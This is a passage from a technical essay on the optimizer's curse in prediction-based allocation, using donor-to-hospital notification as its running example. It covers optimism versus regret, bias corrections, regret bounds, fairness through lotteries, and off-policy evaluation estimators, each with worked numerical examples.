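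To prove the first inequality, we start from V̂(x̂) ≥ V̂(x*), which holds in every sample because x̂ has the highest estimated value of all feasible allocations and x* is one of them. We then average both sides over the samples. Since x* depends only on the true weights, it is the same in every sample, and the average of V̂(x*) is V(x*). The second inequality holds because no feasible allocation has a true value above V(x*).

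Ben-Haim gives this argument for a choice among single options. It does not require the errors to be normal, independent or equally large, and the capacities matter only because they determine which allocations are feasible. It does require x* to stay fixed while the data vary, so it would fail for x̂, because the errors affect which edges x̂ includes.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, use an identity for randomised experiments that also ties optimism to regret in an allocation:

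V̂(x̂) − V(x̂) = [V̂(x̂) − V(x*)] + [V(x*) − V(x̂)].

The left side is the optimism and the last bracket is the regret. By the first inequality, the other bracket is zero or more on average, so expected regret is at most expected optimism. If the forecast is too high by three responses on average, the chosen allocation falls short of the best one by at most three responses on average. Optimism can be much larger than regret. With the ten equal hospitals, optimism is three percentage points and regret is zero.

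In the two-donor example from the first section, the better matching is worth 10 percentage points and the other is worth 8. If each of the four weights has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, a planner who chooses the matching with the higher estimated total will choose the wrong one 31% of the time. The chosen matching has an average estimated value of 10.8 points but an average true value of 9.4, so the expected optimism is 1.4 points. Of this, 0.6 is regret, the average loss from not always choosing the better matching.

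Predictions are calibrated if the cases given the same prediction have true rates that average to it. This differs from unbiasedness, which requires estimates to be right on average for a given true rate. The estimates for the ten hospitals are unbiased but badly calibrated, because hospitals with estimates of 7% and 1% both have a true rate of 4%. The plug-in allocation would have no expected optimism if the average true weights, given the whole set of predictions, always equalled those predictions. Calibration on average, as in the Facebook model, does not ensure this.

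### What makes optimism larger or smaller

When the options are equally good, optimism grows in proportion to the noise in the estimates. A planner needs four times as much data to halve it. With 10,000 notifications per hospital, the highest of the ten estimates would average 4.3%. Optimism also grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. With 100 hospitals and 100 notifications for each, the highest estimate would average 9.6%.

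Having more options can lead to a better choice. In Thaler's example, a university department that interviews more candidates for a post will tend to hire somebody better, but that person is also more likely to fall short of its expectations.

The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because a clearly better option tends to be chosen even without a lucky error in its estimate. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a standard error of 1. Their original figures for expected disappointment were too low. They replaced them in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), but the old figures still appear elsewhere, for instance in Ben-Haim's notes.

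The old figures appear to measure the gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the best option, instead of the true value of the chosen option. If so, they are the first bracket in the identity above, and subtracting them from the corrected figures gives the expected regret:

| Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Original figure | Corrected figure (optimism) | Difference (regret) |
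|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The correction matters in practice. At Δ = 2, where the best option is two standard errors above the next, a planner using the original figure would conclude that the curse can be ignored, but the true optimism is four times that figure. When the gap is large, almost all the remaining optimism comes from the rare cases in which a worse option is chosen.

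Positive correlation between the errors also reduces optimism. Smith and Winkler use an example with two equally good options, each equally likely to have a high or a low estimate. This would be the case if both hospitals had a true response rate of 4% and each estimate were either 2% or 6%. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate averages 5%. If the errors are always the same, the higher estimate is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, so it averages the correct 4%. If they are always opposite, the higher estimate is always 6%. For any number of equally good options whose normal errors have a common correlation ρ, the optimism is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

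In the Facebook system, the errors for one donor were probably highly correlated across hospitals, since most of the important features described only the donor. If the model overestimates a donor's willingness to act by the same amount for every hospital, the error cannot affect which hospital the system recommends to that donor. It would matter if the system could notify only some of the donors, because the system would then favour those whose willingness the model had overestimated.

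Summing over many donors does not remove the upward bias. Suppose 1,000 donors each have ten possible hospitals, with a true response probability of 4% at each and independent prediction errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The highest prediction for each donor averages 5.5%, so a planner who assigns each donor to the hospital with the highest prediction forecasts about 55 responses but can expect only 40. The variation between donors largely averages out, so the forecast will be between 54 and 56 nearly every time, which makes it look precise even though it is more than a third too high.

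Even small errors can produce a sizeable apparent gain. In McElfresh and colleagues' simulations, each donor had about 100 possible recipients, and the highest of 100 independent normal errors averages 2.5 standard deviations above zero. If every recipient had been equally suitable for a given donor, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points would have created an apparent gain of 0.25 points, or 7% of the average predicted rate. That is within the 5–10% gain estimated in the simulations, though the randomised test later found a gain among real donors.

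### A wrong forecast and a wrong choice

A planner can choose well and still overestimate the value of the choice. Gelman makes this point about decision trees, where the "curse" is in the estimate of the tree's value and the decisions can be sound. In the example of the ten equal hospitals, the planner has data from 100 notifications for each and no other reason to prefer one. Choosing the hospital with the highest estimate is therefore the best available rule, whatever the true rates turn out to be, and the only error is the forecast of 7%.

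The same holds for allocations under somewhat stricter conditions. Suppose the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, and the true weights are roughly normally distributed, with nothing to distinguish the edges in advance. The best guess at each true weight is then a + bŵ, where ŵ is the estimated weight and a and b > 0 are the same for every edge. If all feasible allocations use the same number of edges, this adjustment changes their totals but not their ranking, so the plug-in allocation is still the one to choose.

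A wrong forecast can still lead the planner to cancel a programme that works because it delivers less than promised, or to pay for a new allocation system whose gain does not cover its cost. Berman and colleagues consider the second kind of decision for firms that test a new version of a product against a well-optimised existing one. The firm needs to know whether the new version beats the existing one by enough to justify switching, so the size of the estimate matters as well as the ranking.

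Unequal noise can also make the planner less likely to choose the best hospital. Suppose one hospital's true rate rises to 5.5% and the other nine stay at 4%. If the planner has 100 past notifications for each, the best hospital has the highest estimate about 26% of the time, with ties settled by lot. If the planner instead has 10,000 notifications for the best hospital and still only 100 for each of the others, the best hospital's estimate will almost always lie between 5% and 6%. Each of the others has a 21% chance of an estimate of 6% or more, so at least one of the nine will very likely reach 6% and beat the best hospital.

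The best hospital is now chosen only about 12% of the time. Having a hundred times as much data on it has more than halved its chance of being chosen, because chance error can no longer raise its estimate but can still raise those of the other hospitals. The planner loses 1.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 when there was equally little data on all ten. Most response data are uneven in this way, since large hospitals have long records and new ones have hardly any. Shrinkage can correct for this unevenness by pulling estimates based on little data further towards the average.

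### Estimating the optimism from the same data

Holding back some data to check the estimated value can show how far it is too high, but this leaves less data for choosing the allocation, and some bias can remain even after the split. Several analytic methods instead use all the data to choose the allocation, then calculate how much its value is likely to be overestimated.

In the ten-hospital example, the highest estimate averages 4 + 1.54σ, where σ is the standard error in percentage points. This average rises by 1.54 points for each one-point increase in σ. Multiplying that slope by σ gives the optimism, 1.54σ. A planner who can work out how quickly the best estimated total would rise with more noise can therefore work out how much the existing noise has added to it.

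Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong (2021), in *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, turn this relation into a correction for any problem with a linear objective and a known set of feasible decisions, which includes the assignment problem. In its simplest form, for the plug-in allocation, the procedure works edge by edge:

1. Add random noise with a variance of h² + 2hσ to one estimated weight. This raises the standard deviation of its error from σ to exactly σ + h.
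2. Solve the problem again and record the average change in the best total.
3. Divide this change by h to get the slope, and multiply by σ to get the edge's contribution to the optimism.

The sum of these contributions, called the Variance Gradient Correction, is then subtracted from the estimated value. A small h gives less bias but more variance.

Their motivating example has 100 items, of which 14 are worth 1 each and 86 are worth −1. The planner has three noisy observations of each item and selects every item with a positive average. These are the expected results:

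| Estimate of the selection's value | Average |
|---|---|
| Sum of the estimates for the selected items | 18.36 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | −1.86 |
| Variance Gradient Correction | 2.95 |
| True value | 2.97 |

The expected optimism is 15.4. The best selection is worth 14, so the expected regret is 11.0. Cross-validation here means choosing with two of the three observations and evaluating with the third. It underestimates the value, which makes selecting nothing look better. Its estimate is close to correct for a selection based on two observations, whose true value is −1.87. But the planner has three observations, and with so little data the third makes a large difference.

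Gupta and colleagues also prove that the relative error of their correction approaches zero as the problem grows, even if each weight is still estimated from little data. The proof requires that the problem split into many separate parts once a few constraints or variables are removed, as it would with thousands of donors who share a handful of hospital capacities. In a case study of emergency medical dispatch based on cardiac arrests in Ontario, the correction estimated performance more accurately than cross-validation did.

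The method assumes unbiased estimates with roughly normal errors and known standard errors. The errors can be correlated if the planner knows the correlations. Average response rates from large samples for each hospital come close to meeting these conditions. Boosted-tree predictions generally don't, because training tends to pull them towards the average, the same trees affect thousands of edges, and the model supplies no standard errors.

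The Akaike information criterion corrects for using the same data to fit a statistical model and to judge its fit. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) extend this correction to the cost of the decision based on the model. They assume independent samples from one distribution and a known cost function, and use a second-order Taylor expansion to calculate how the fitted parameters affect the decision and its cost. Their method requires solving the optimisation problem only once, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation requires solving it again for every observation.

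In a test on a 40-asset portfolio with 100 observations, the criterion identified the best setting for how cautious the portfolio should be. The uncorrected estimate underestimated costs, and five-fold cross-validation overestimated them.

This approach seems less suited to matchings than to portfolios. Portfolio weights can change gradually as the estimates change, but a matching stays the same until it suddenly switches. The criterion also targets a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. When options are tied, as with the ten hospitals, optimism shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so a correction of order 1/n would leave most of it uncorrected.

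Planners may also want a confidence interval for the chosen allocation's value. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) derives one from the fact that the winner's estimate must exceed the runner-up's. If the estimates are independent and normal, the winner's estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's estimate. The corrected estimate is the true value that would make the winner's observed estimate the median of this distribution. It is as likely to be too high as too low, whichever allocation wins.

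The size of the correction depends on how close the race was. If the winning hospital has an estimate of 7% with a standard error of 2 points, the method gives:

| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 4% | 6.8% |
| 6% | 4.9% |
| 6.8% | −6.7% |

When the winner is far ahead, the correction almost disappears, as it should. When the winner is barely ahead, the correction becomes unreliable, and in this example it gives a negative rate, which is impossible. An observation just above the cut-off is evidence that the true value is low but provides little information about how low, so the confidence intervals can become extremely wide.

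An alternative is to widen the ordinary interval enough to cover all the options at once, which for ten hospitals means 7% plus or minus 5.6 points instead of 3.9. This is safe, but the interval is wider than necessary when there is a clear winner. Andrews and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches in a hybrid interval, which was usually shorter than either of the others in simulations based on their applications. The hybrid interval covers the true value at the stated rate on average across winners, but not necessarily for each one. All three intervals assume approximately normal estimates with a known or well-estimated covariance matrix.

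The corrections can be large with real data. In an experiment on matching donations to a charity, the corrected estimates for the best-performing offer lay below the conventional confidence interval. Andrews and colleagues also considered a problem closer to allocation, choosing the top third of neighbourhoods by estimated economic prospects for children in each of 50 US commuting zones. Conventional estimates were severely biased in many zones. The corrected estimates were lower and more uncertain, but still strongly indicated that moving to the selected neighbourhoods would bring gains.

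These intervals help a planner judge a choice but not make a better one. Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulated experiments and found none that was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data for selection and evaluation, had the least bias when the treatments were similar, but the uncorrected estimate did best when the differences were large. Removing bias also tends to add variance, which can leave a firm unable to tell whether the winner is worth adopting. Choosing the treatment with the highest uncorrected estimate gave the lowest regret. But their basic model gives all treatments the same variance, so this result doesn't carry over to the hospital with 10,000 notifications and its nine lightly tested competitors.

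Corrections for sampling noise also miss errors that more data of the same kind would not remove. Suppose a hospital's past notifications went mainly to unusually willing donors. Its estimated response rate could be 7%, with a standard error of 0.2 points, while the rate among the donors the planner now wants to notify is 4%. The high estimate makes the planner likely to choose that hospital, and because the standard error is small, the correction would barely lower the estimate.

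## When prediction errors change the allocation

Overestimating the weight on a chosen pair makes the forecast too high, but it reduces responses only if it changes which pairs the algorithm chooses. This depends on which edges the errors affect, so a small error can change the allocation even when a larger one elsewhere would not.

### Errors that cancel

In the two-donor example, the better matching sends donor A to hospital 2 and donor B to hospital 1. The table shows what several errors do to the estimated totals, in percentage points:

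| Error in the model | Better matching | Other matching | True value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Donor A 3 points too high at both hospitals | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Hospital 1 3 points too high for both donors | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Donor A 3 points too high at hospital 1 only | 10 | 11 | 8 |

Each matching uses exactly one of A's edges, so an error that raises both edges by 3 points adds 3 points to both totals and doesn't change which is higher. The same is true of an error that affects everybody at hospital 1 equally. But if only A's weight at hospital 1 is too high, as with the mistaken 9% in the first section, the other matching is chosen.

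We can split the error on each edge into a part shared by all of that person's edges, a part shared by all of that option's edges, and a remainder. If every allocation serves everybody and fills every place, the shared parts add the same amount to every allocation's total, so only the remainder can change which allocation is chosen.

This cancellation works for errors of a fixed number of points. Response models often err by a proportion, and a proportional error cancels only if it is the same for everybody. If both of A's predicted weights are k times their true values and B's are correct, the better matching has a predicted lead of 3 − k points, so the worse matching is chosen once k exceeds 3.

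Errors also fail to cancel when there are too few places for every donor. Suppose hospital 2 closes and hospital 1 still takes one donor. A is now the right choice, because A's response probability is 6% and B's is 5%. If the model overestimates B by 3 points everywhere, which was harmless when both donors had a place, B's estimate is 8%, so the planner chooses B and loses one percentage point.

Spare capacity also lets errors about an option change the allocation. Facebook's hospitals have no limit on notifications, so an error that shifts a donor's predictions equally for all hospitals doesn't change which hospital the system picks for that donor, but an error that shifts one hospital's predictions for all donors can. If the model overestimates one hospital by 0.2 points for all donors, the system picks that hospital for every donor whose best alternative is less than 0.2 points better.

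These results apply to maximising a sum, and other allocation rules can respond differently. *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?* (2026) studies stable matching, in which both sides rank each other and no two parties prefer each other to their assigned partners. Edits that removed one common component from the scores reduced welfare more than random edits of the same size. In that setting, errors with a shared pattern may therefore do more harm than random ones.

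### The worst-case bound

We can limit the regret without knowing the pattern of the errors. Let ε be the largest error on any edge and n the number of pairs in an allocation. The estimated value of any allocation is then within nε of its true value, so

V(x*) ≤ V̂(x*) + nε ≤ V̂(x̂) + nε ≤ V(x̂) + 2nε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors. The middle step holds because x̂ has the highest estimated value. Regret is therefore at most 2nε, twice the number of pairs times the largest error.

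The two-donor example can reach this limit. If the model underestimates each edge of the better matching by half a point and overestimates each edge of the other by the same amount, both matchings have an estimated total of 9. Breaking the tie the wrong way loses 2 points, which equals 2 × 2 × 0.5. If all the errors are smaller than half a point, the planner will always choose correctly.

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) proves a version for any linear objective and linear constraints. In this version, regret is at most twice the maximum Euclidean length of a decision times the average Euclidean length of the prediction error. A few very bad predictions therefore matter less. But the bound includes errors on all edges, even edges that no sensible allocation would use.

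Such bounds are usually loose. With 1,000 pairs and errors of up to 3 percentage points, 2nε is 60 responses, but at a response rate of 4% the whole allocation yields only 40. Regret reaches the bound only if the model underestimates every edge of the best allocation by ε and overestimates every edge of the chosen one by ε.

Independent errors do far less damage. Suppose a donor has two possible hospitals and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The expected regret is then at most 0.24σ, whatever the true difference between the hospitals, because the planner loses little by choosing wrongly when the difference is small and seldom chooses wrongly when it is large. Expected regret is highest when the difference is about 1.1σ, at which point the planner chooses the worse hospital 23% of the time. If σ is one percentage point, the expected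 regret is at most 2.4 responses per 1,000 donors.

### Why a gap speeds up learning

When one allocation is clearly better than the next, regret falls faster than the errors do. For the two donors, whose better matching leads by 2 points, the table extends the earlier calculation with independent normal errors to other error sizes:

| Standard deviation of each error | Chance of the wrong matching | Expected regret |
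|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 40% | 0.80 points |
| 2 points | 31% | 0.62 points |
| 1 point | 16% | 0.32 points |
| 0.5 points | 2% | 0.05 points |

Halving the errors from 4 points to 2 hardly reduces the regret, but halving them from 1 point to 0.5 reduces it by a factor of seven.

Hu and colleagues turn this into a general result about how quickly a planner learns. They consider many cases with different features, and therefore different gaps between the best decision and the next best. Their margin condition limits how often the gap is small by requiring that the probability of a gap between 0 and δ be at most proportional to δ^α, for some α ≥ 0. An α of 0 imposes no limit, and an α of 1 fits gaps that are spread evenly near zero. Exact ties don't count, because the tied decisions are equally good.

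A prediction error of size ε can change the decision only if the gap is not much larger than ε. The frequency of such cases is proportional to ε^α, and each adds at most an amount proportional to ε to the regret, so regret shrinks like ε^(1+α). With N past observations, the errors of a well-behaved model shrink like 1/√N, so regret shrinks like N^(−(1+α)/2), faster than the worst-case bound of 1/√N. If α is 1, four times as much data reduces regret to a quarter, while the worst-case bound falls only to a half.

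In the paper's illustration, the right decision depends only on whether a feature x is positive or negative, and the planner has to estimate the cut-off. Decisions are wrong only when x lies between zero and the estimated cut-off, where they also cost least. Hu and colleagues ran 500 simulations at each of many sample sizes between 32 and 2,048. Regret fell like N^(−1.02), almost exactly the predicted 1/N. (Training directly on the cost of past decisions gave a slower rate, about N^(−0.67).)

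The result is somewhat optimistic for real allocation systems. It assumes that the model can represent the true weights, so that its errors vanish with enough data. It also assumes that the planner has seen outcomes for every edge in past cases, whereas a notification system records a response only to the option it offered. Hu and colleagues list such partial feedback among the settings that need further study. In a large matching, the second-best allocation may differ from the best by a single swap, so the gap between them will usually be tiny. The condition is more useful when the problem splits into small separate choices, as it does for Facebook's donors.

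### Experiments with added noise

Researchers can measure how much a given amount of error worsens an allocation by adding noise to known weights, running the algorithm on the noisy weights and scoring its choice on the true ones. *A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Gao and Cai, 2026) uses this method for auctions of advertising space inside AI-written answers. A user reads the answer in order and stops at the first click, so each advertisement reduces the chance of clicks on later ones. The aim is to maximise the expected value of the clicks to the advertisers.

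Each simulated auction had six advertisers, four positions and room for at most three advertisements. The researchers multiplied each true click probability by exp(σZ), where Z is an independent standard normal number, and capped the result at 1. At σ = 0.5, an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the estimate by 1.65. They tested two rules, among others. One was their own auction, which gives advertisers a reason to bid honestly. The other was a reference rule without that property, which exactly maximises a simplified measure of value. These are the results for 1,000 auctions in which the true click probabilities lay between 0 and 20%, as shares of the best achievable value:

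| Noise (σ) | New auction: average | New auction: 5th percentile | Reference rule: average | Reference rule: 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 83% | 99% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 72% | 94% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 61% | 88% | 68% |

Errors of about 10% reduced value by roughly one percentage point, and tripling the noise raised the reference rule's loss to about 6 points. This fits with small errors mostly affecting choices that matter little. But the averages understate the risk in a single auction. At the highest noise level, the reference rule lost 12 points on average but at least 32 in the worst 5% of cases. Results were similar with more varied click probabilities.

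When click probabilities are correct, the new auction guarantees at least half of the best possible value in expectation, but with noise at σ = 0.5, the lowest share was 26%. An algorithm's approximation guarantee holds for the weights it receives, so Jiang and colleagues describe theirs as conditional on accurate click probabilities.

An older rule picks a range of click probabilities at random and considers only advertisements in that range. It seemed to benefit from noise, as its average rose from 39% to 47%. Noise spreads the estimates out, so fewer ranges are empty. Jiang and colleagues warn against taking the rise as evidence that the rule is robust.

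The simulated auctions were small and the prediction errors were independent. A real model's errors would be correlated across pairs, so they could do less or more damage to the allocation, depending on how much they cancel out.

*Multi-Dimensional Matching in Market Design* (2026) reports a similar pattern for noise in people's stated preferences. Its matching method beat random allocation at every noise level and for all five preference distributions tested, including heavy-tailed ones. But its advantage shrank towards zero as the noise grew, since maximising over independent noise alone is in effect random allocation.

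### Who bears the errors

Regret is a total, so it can be zero even when prediction errors determine who gets an offer. Suppose that everyone in two equally large groups has a true response probability of 4%. One group has long records, and its estimates have a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The other has short records and a standard error of 2 points. If the planner has offers for a tenth of the people and picks the highest raw estimates, more than 99% of the offers go to the group with short records. If the planner has offers for nine tenths, more than 99% of those left out belong to that same group.

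When places are scarce, a model that pulls uncertain estimates towards the average can exclude the people whose estimates are uncertain. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) gives the example of a job portal that recommends one candidate. The portal's data identify a good majority candidate. They also show that one of n minority candidates is very slightly better, but not which one. To maximise expected value, the portal recommends the majority candidate. It loses almost nothing by doing so, but the best minority candidate has no chance of being recommended. The portal would also gain almost nothing from learning more about the minority candidates, so the situation is likely to persist.

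Individuals can suffer in the same way. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, point out that a model may give a person a low score because the few similar people in the data all happened to do badly. More data do not always help, because the recorded features may not distinguish people well. In a standard US income dataset, 95% of people have the same recorded features as others in both the high-income and low-income classes.

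Choosing the highest estimates also turns small differences between them into all-or-nothing outcomes, as when Max left some blood banks without notifications. Repeating the allocation makes this worse. If a quarter of people receive an offer in each of five rounds, 75% never receive one when the ranking stays the same, compared with 24% when each round uses a fresh lottery.

### The case for lotteries

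Jain and colleagues argue that planners should often allocate scarce goods partly by lot. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who held that a stronger claim to a good does not cancel a weaker one. If two patients need one kidney and would have 51% and 49% chances of surviving with it, always giving it to the first ignores the second patient's nearly equal claim. Broome proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims, which gives even the loser a chance. He considers that chance a partial substitute for the good itself.

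The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can also be very unfair. If two patients' chances of survival are 99% and 1%, the patient with the 1% chance will occasionally win. A weighted lottery lowers expected survival by just under one percentage point both here and in the earlier case, but here the planner has good reason to think that one claim is far stronger. Jain and colleagues accept the point and propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates outright and draws lots only among those near the cut-off.

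They also suggest that, because predicted claims are only estimates, the benefit a planner appears to give up by drawing lots may be illusory. This is only partly true. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that if the planner has a full probability model, some choice without a lottery always maximises expected benefit. The value of a lottery is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, so it cannot exceed the best of them. A lottery sacrifices no expected benefit only when the candidates have equal expected values, and uncertainty alone does not make them equal.

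Goldberg and colleagues defend lotteries for planners who don't trust any probability model and have only a range of plausible values for each candidate. Suppose ten candidates compete for three places and all their ranges overlap. Any fixed choice of three might include none of the true top three. A lottery that gives everybody a 30% chance selects, on average, 0.9 of the true top three, whoever they are. This is a good argument for grant panels, where a few reviewers score each proposal. It is weaker for a response model fitted to millions of notifications, and Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be suboptimal where well-calibrated predictions exist. The case for lotteries in allocation by predicted response therefore rests mainly on fairness.

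Either argument requires a rule for deciding which candidates the data cannot separate. The Swiss National Science Foundation ranks grant proposals by estimated quality and sets a provisional funding line at the last proposal it could afford. It funds proposals whose uncertainty intervals lie entirely above the line, rejects those whose intervals lie entirely below it, and draws lots among the rest. When Goldberg and colleagues applied this rule to 353 proposals from 2020, 28.0% received funding outright and 3.7% entered the lottery, where each had a 54% chance of being funded.

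In the same data, the rule reduced some proposals' chances from 75% to 52% when the number of grants rose from 89 to 90. Other funders, including the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy, draw lots among all proposals above a quality threshold, so a clearly better proposal can lose to a clearly worse one.

### What lotteries cost

Lotteries also work when options have capacities. The planner sets a probability for each edge so that the probabilities add up to one for every person and every place. By a theorem of Birkhoff, which Singh and colleagues use for rankings, any such table of probabilities is a weighted average of complete matchings, so the planner can draw one of these matchings at random. *Fair-by-design matching* (2018) shows that, if all the edges are equally valuable, a lottery over matchings can raise the worst chances of being matched as far as possible and still match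 as many people as any single matching could.

With unequal weights, a lottery's expected loss is its chance of drawing an inferior matching multiplied by the amount lost. Suppose the planner's estimates for the two donors are exactly right but have standard errors of 2 points. With no other information, the planner would give the apparently better matching a 69% chance of actually being better. A lottery that drew each matching with its probability of being the better one would lose 0.6 of the 10 points on average.

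Singh and colleagues define fairness in much this way. In a fully fair ranking, a candidate who is among the best k with probability ρ gets one of the top k positions with probability ρ. They also allow weaker versions, which guarantee a chosen fraction of that probability. In the job portal example, full fairness would require the portal to pick one of the n minority candidates at random, so with 100 candidates it would lose about 99% of the value.

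Measured losses are much smaller. Jain and colleagues used Swiss data on 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance, and simulated giving a quarter of them places on support programmes. The aim was to reach people who would stay unemployed for at least a year, as 44% did. When the people with the highest predicted risk of this got the places, 63.3% of places went to people who did stay unemployed that long. Allocating half of the places by lottery among the people closest to the cut-off reduced this share by only 0.8 percentage points, because the predictions hardly distinguish between those people.

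The loss was smaller still when the lottery reflected how uncertain each prediction was. The researchers trained 11 models on random halves of the training data. People whom all 11 models ranked in the top quarter got a place outright, and everyone else's chance was proportional to the number of models that ranked them there. With random forests, which average many decision trees, this method allocated 32% of the places by lot and reduced the share from 64.3% to 64.1%. A lottery of the same size around the cut-off reduced it to 63.7%. These figures concern who would have stayed unemployed without help, so they do not show how a lottery would affect the number of people who find jobs.

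For film recommendations based on MovieLens ratings, Singh and colleagues found that full fairness reduced a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point. The largest drop in any setting was 2%, which they note is quite substantial by industry standards.

They also ran a randomised test at a computer science conference in 2020, where a website recommended papers to 461 active users. Sampling each paper's relevance from an assumed distribution roughly halved the number of papers with the least exposure. Users viewed about 10.8 pages of recommendations on average with or without the sampling. Those who received the sampled rankings read 28% fewer abstracts and saved more bookmarks, but neither difference was statistically significant. The test had too few users to rule out a considerable drop in engagement.

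## Estimating an allocation's value from past data

A randomised test measures what an allocation achieves, but it takes time and exposes people to a policy that may be worse, so planners often estimate a new policy's value from records made under the old one. Each record shows only how a person responded to the option they received. If a donor ignored a notification about hospital 1, nobody knows whether they would have responded to one about hospital 2.

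Analysts can check a response model by comparing its predictions with the responses in held-out records. They can't check a new policy this way, because many of those records contain no response to the option the policy would choose.

### Three estimators

Suppose there are N past cases. Person i received an option that the old policy gave them with probability pᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 if they responded and 0 if not. For the option that the new policy would choose, the model predicts a response probability of ŵᵢ. Let mᵢ be 1 if the old and new options are the same and 0 if they differ. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, compare three estimates of the new policy's response rate:

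model-based evaluation = (1/N) Σ ŵᵢ

inverse probability weighting (IPW) = (1/N) Σ mᵢyᵢ / pᵢ

augmented IPW = (1/N) Σ [ŵᵢ + mᵢ(yᵢ − ŵᵢ) / pᵢ]

Model-based evaluation uses a prediction for everybody. IPW uses only the people who received the option the new policy recommends, and weights each of them by 1/pᵢ so that they also represent similar people who received something else. Augmented IPW, or the doubly robust estimator, starts with the predictions and corrects them using the people IPW uses.

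Suppose a system notified 1,000 donors, each with an 80% chance of hearing about hospital 1 and a 20% chance of hearing about hospital 2. The new policy would notify the younger half about hospital 1 and the older half about hospital 2.

| Donors | New option | Number who had received it | Responses among them | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 younger | Hospital 1 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
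| 500 older | Hospital 2 | 110 | 5 | 8% |

The model-based estimate is 25 + 40 = 65 responses, or 6.5%. IPW gives 20/0.8 + 5/0.2 = 50 responses, or 5.0%. Augmented IPW corrects the model-based estimate for the model's errors. The model predicted the younger donors' 20 responses exactly, but it predicted 8.8 responses among the 110 older donors, who produced only 5. The correction is therefore (5 − 8.8)/0.2 = −19, which gives 65 − 19 = 46 responses, or 4.6%.

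IPW counts the 110 older donors as 550, although there are only 500, because slightly more of them than expected had heard about hospital 2. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which here gives 50/1,050, or 4.8%. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant for refugee placements.

Like the plug-in allocation, all three methods assume that pairs don't interfere with each other and that past assignments were unrelated to unrecorded features. The planner must also choose the new policy without using the cases on which it will be evaluated. Otherwise, selecting on noise will again make the estimated value too optimistic.

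IPW also requires the correct values of pᵢ, and every pairing in the new policy must have had some chance of occurring under the old one. If a system has always sent each donor to the hospital with the highest prediction, IPW cannot estimate the value of the alternatives. Model-based evaluation can estimate the value of pairings that never occurred, but only by extrapolating. The estimate is right on average only if the model's errors average to zero over the new policy's pairings.

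Augmented IPW is unbiased if either the model or the recorded probabilities are correct. Dudík and colleagues show that its bias depends on the product of the errors in the two. Suppose the true response rate is 4%, the model is 2 points too high everywhere and the recorded probabilities are 10% too high. Model-based evaluation is then 2 points too high and IPW is 0.36 points too low, but augmented IPW is only 0.18 points too high.

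Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets. These datasets give the correct label for every case, so the researchers could hide the outcomes of all but one randomly chosen label and compare each estimate with the truth. IPW and augmented IPW were unbiased, and augmented IPW varied less. Model-based evaluation with a linear model was much more biased.

### Where the variance comes from

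For a person with true response probability w, the term in the IPW sum has variance w/p − w². This is large when p is small, because a few people then represent many. With a perfect model, augmented IPW reduces the variance to w(1 − w)/p. Model-based evaluation has no term that depends on p. Its variance comes from which people are sampled and from the data used to train the model.

When responses are rare, augmented IPW is hardly more precise than IPW, even with a perfect model. If the true response rate in the donor example is 5% for both groups, the standard error is 1.24 percentage points for IPW and 1.22 for augmented IPW with a perfect model. If the rate is 50%, the standard errors are 3.6 and 2.8 points. Hayashi, Goda and Saito (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Matching Markets* that the model can account for differences in people's response probabilities, but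 not for the chance in whether each person responds, which causes almost all the variance when responses are rare.

Capacities complicate the standard error further, because giving a place to one person can take it from another. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) studies conferences that assign reviewers to papers by maximising a sum of similarity scores. To hinder collusion between authors and reviewers, the organisers randomised the assignment so that no reviewer could be sure of getting a particular paper. The researchers weighted each observed review by the probability of that reviewer-paper pair under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The estimate requires only each pair's probability, but its standard error also depends on the probability that two pairs are assigned together. They estimated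 those joint probabilities by drawing a million assignments from the conference's algorithm.

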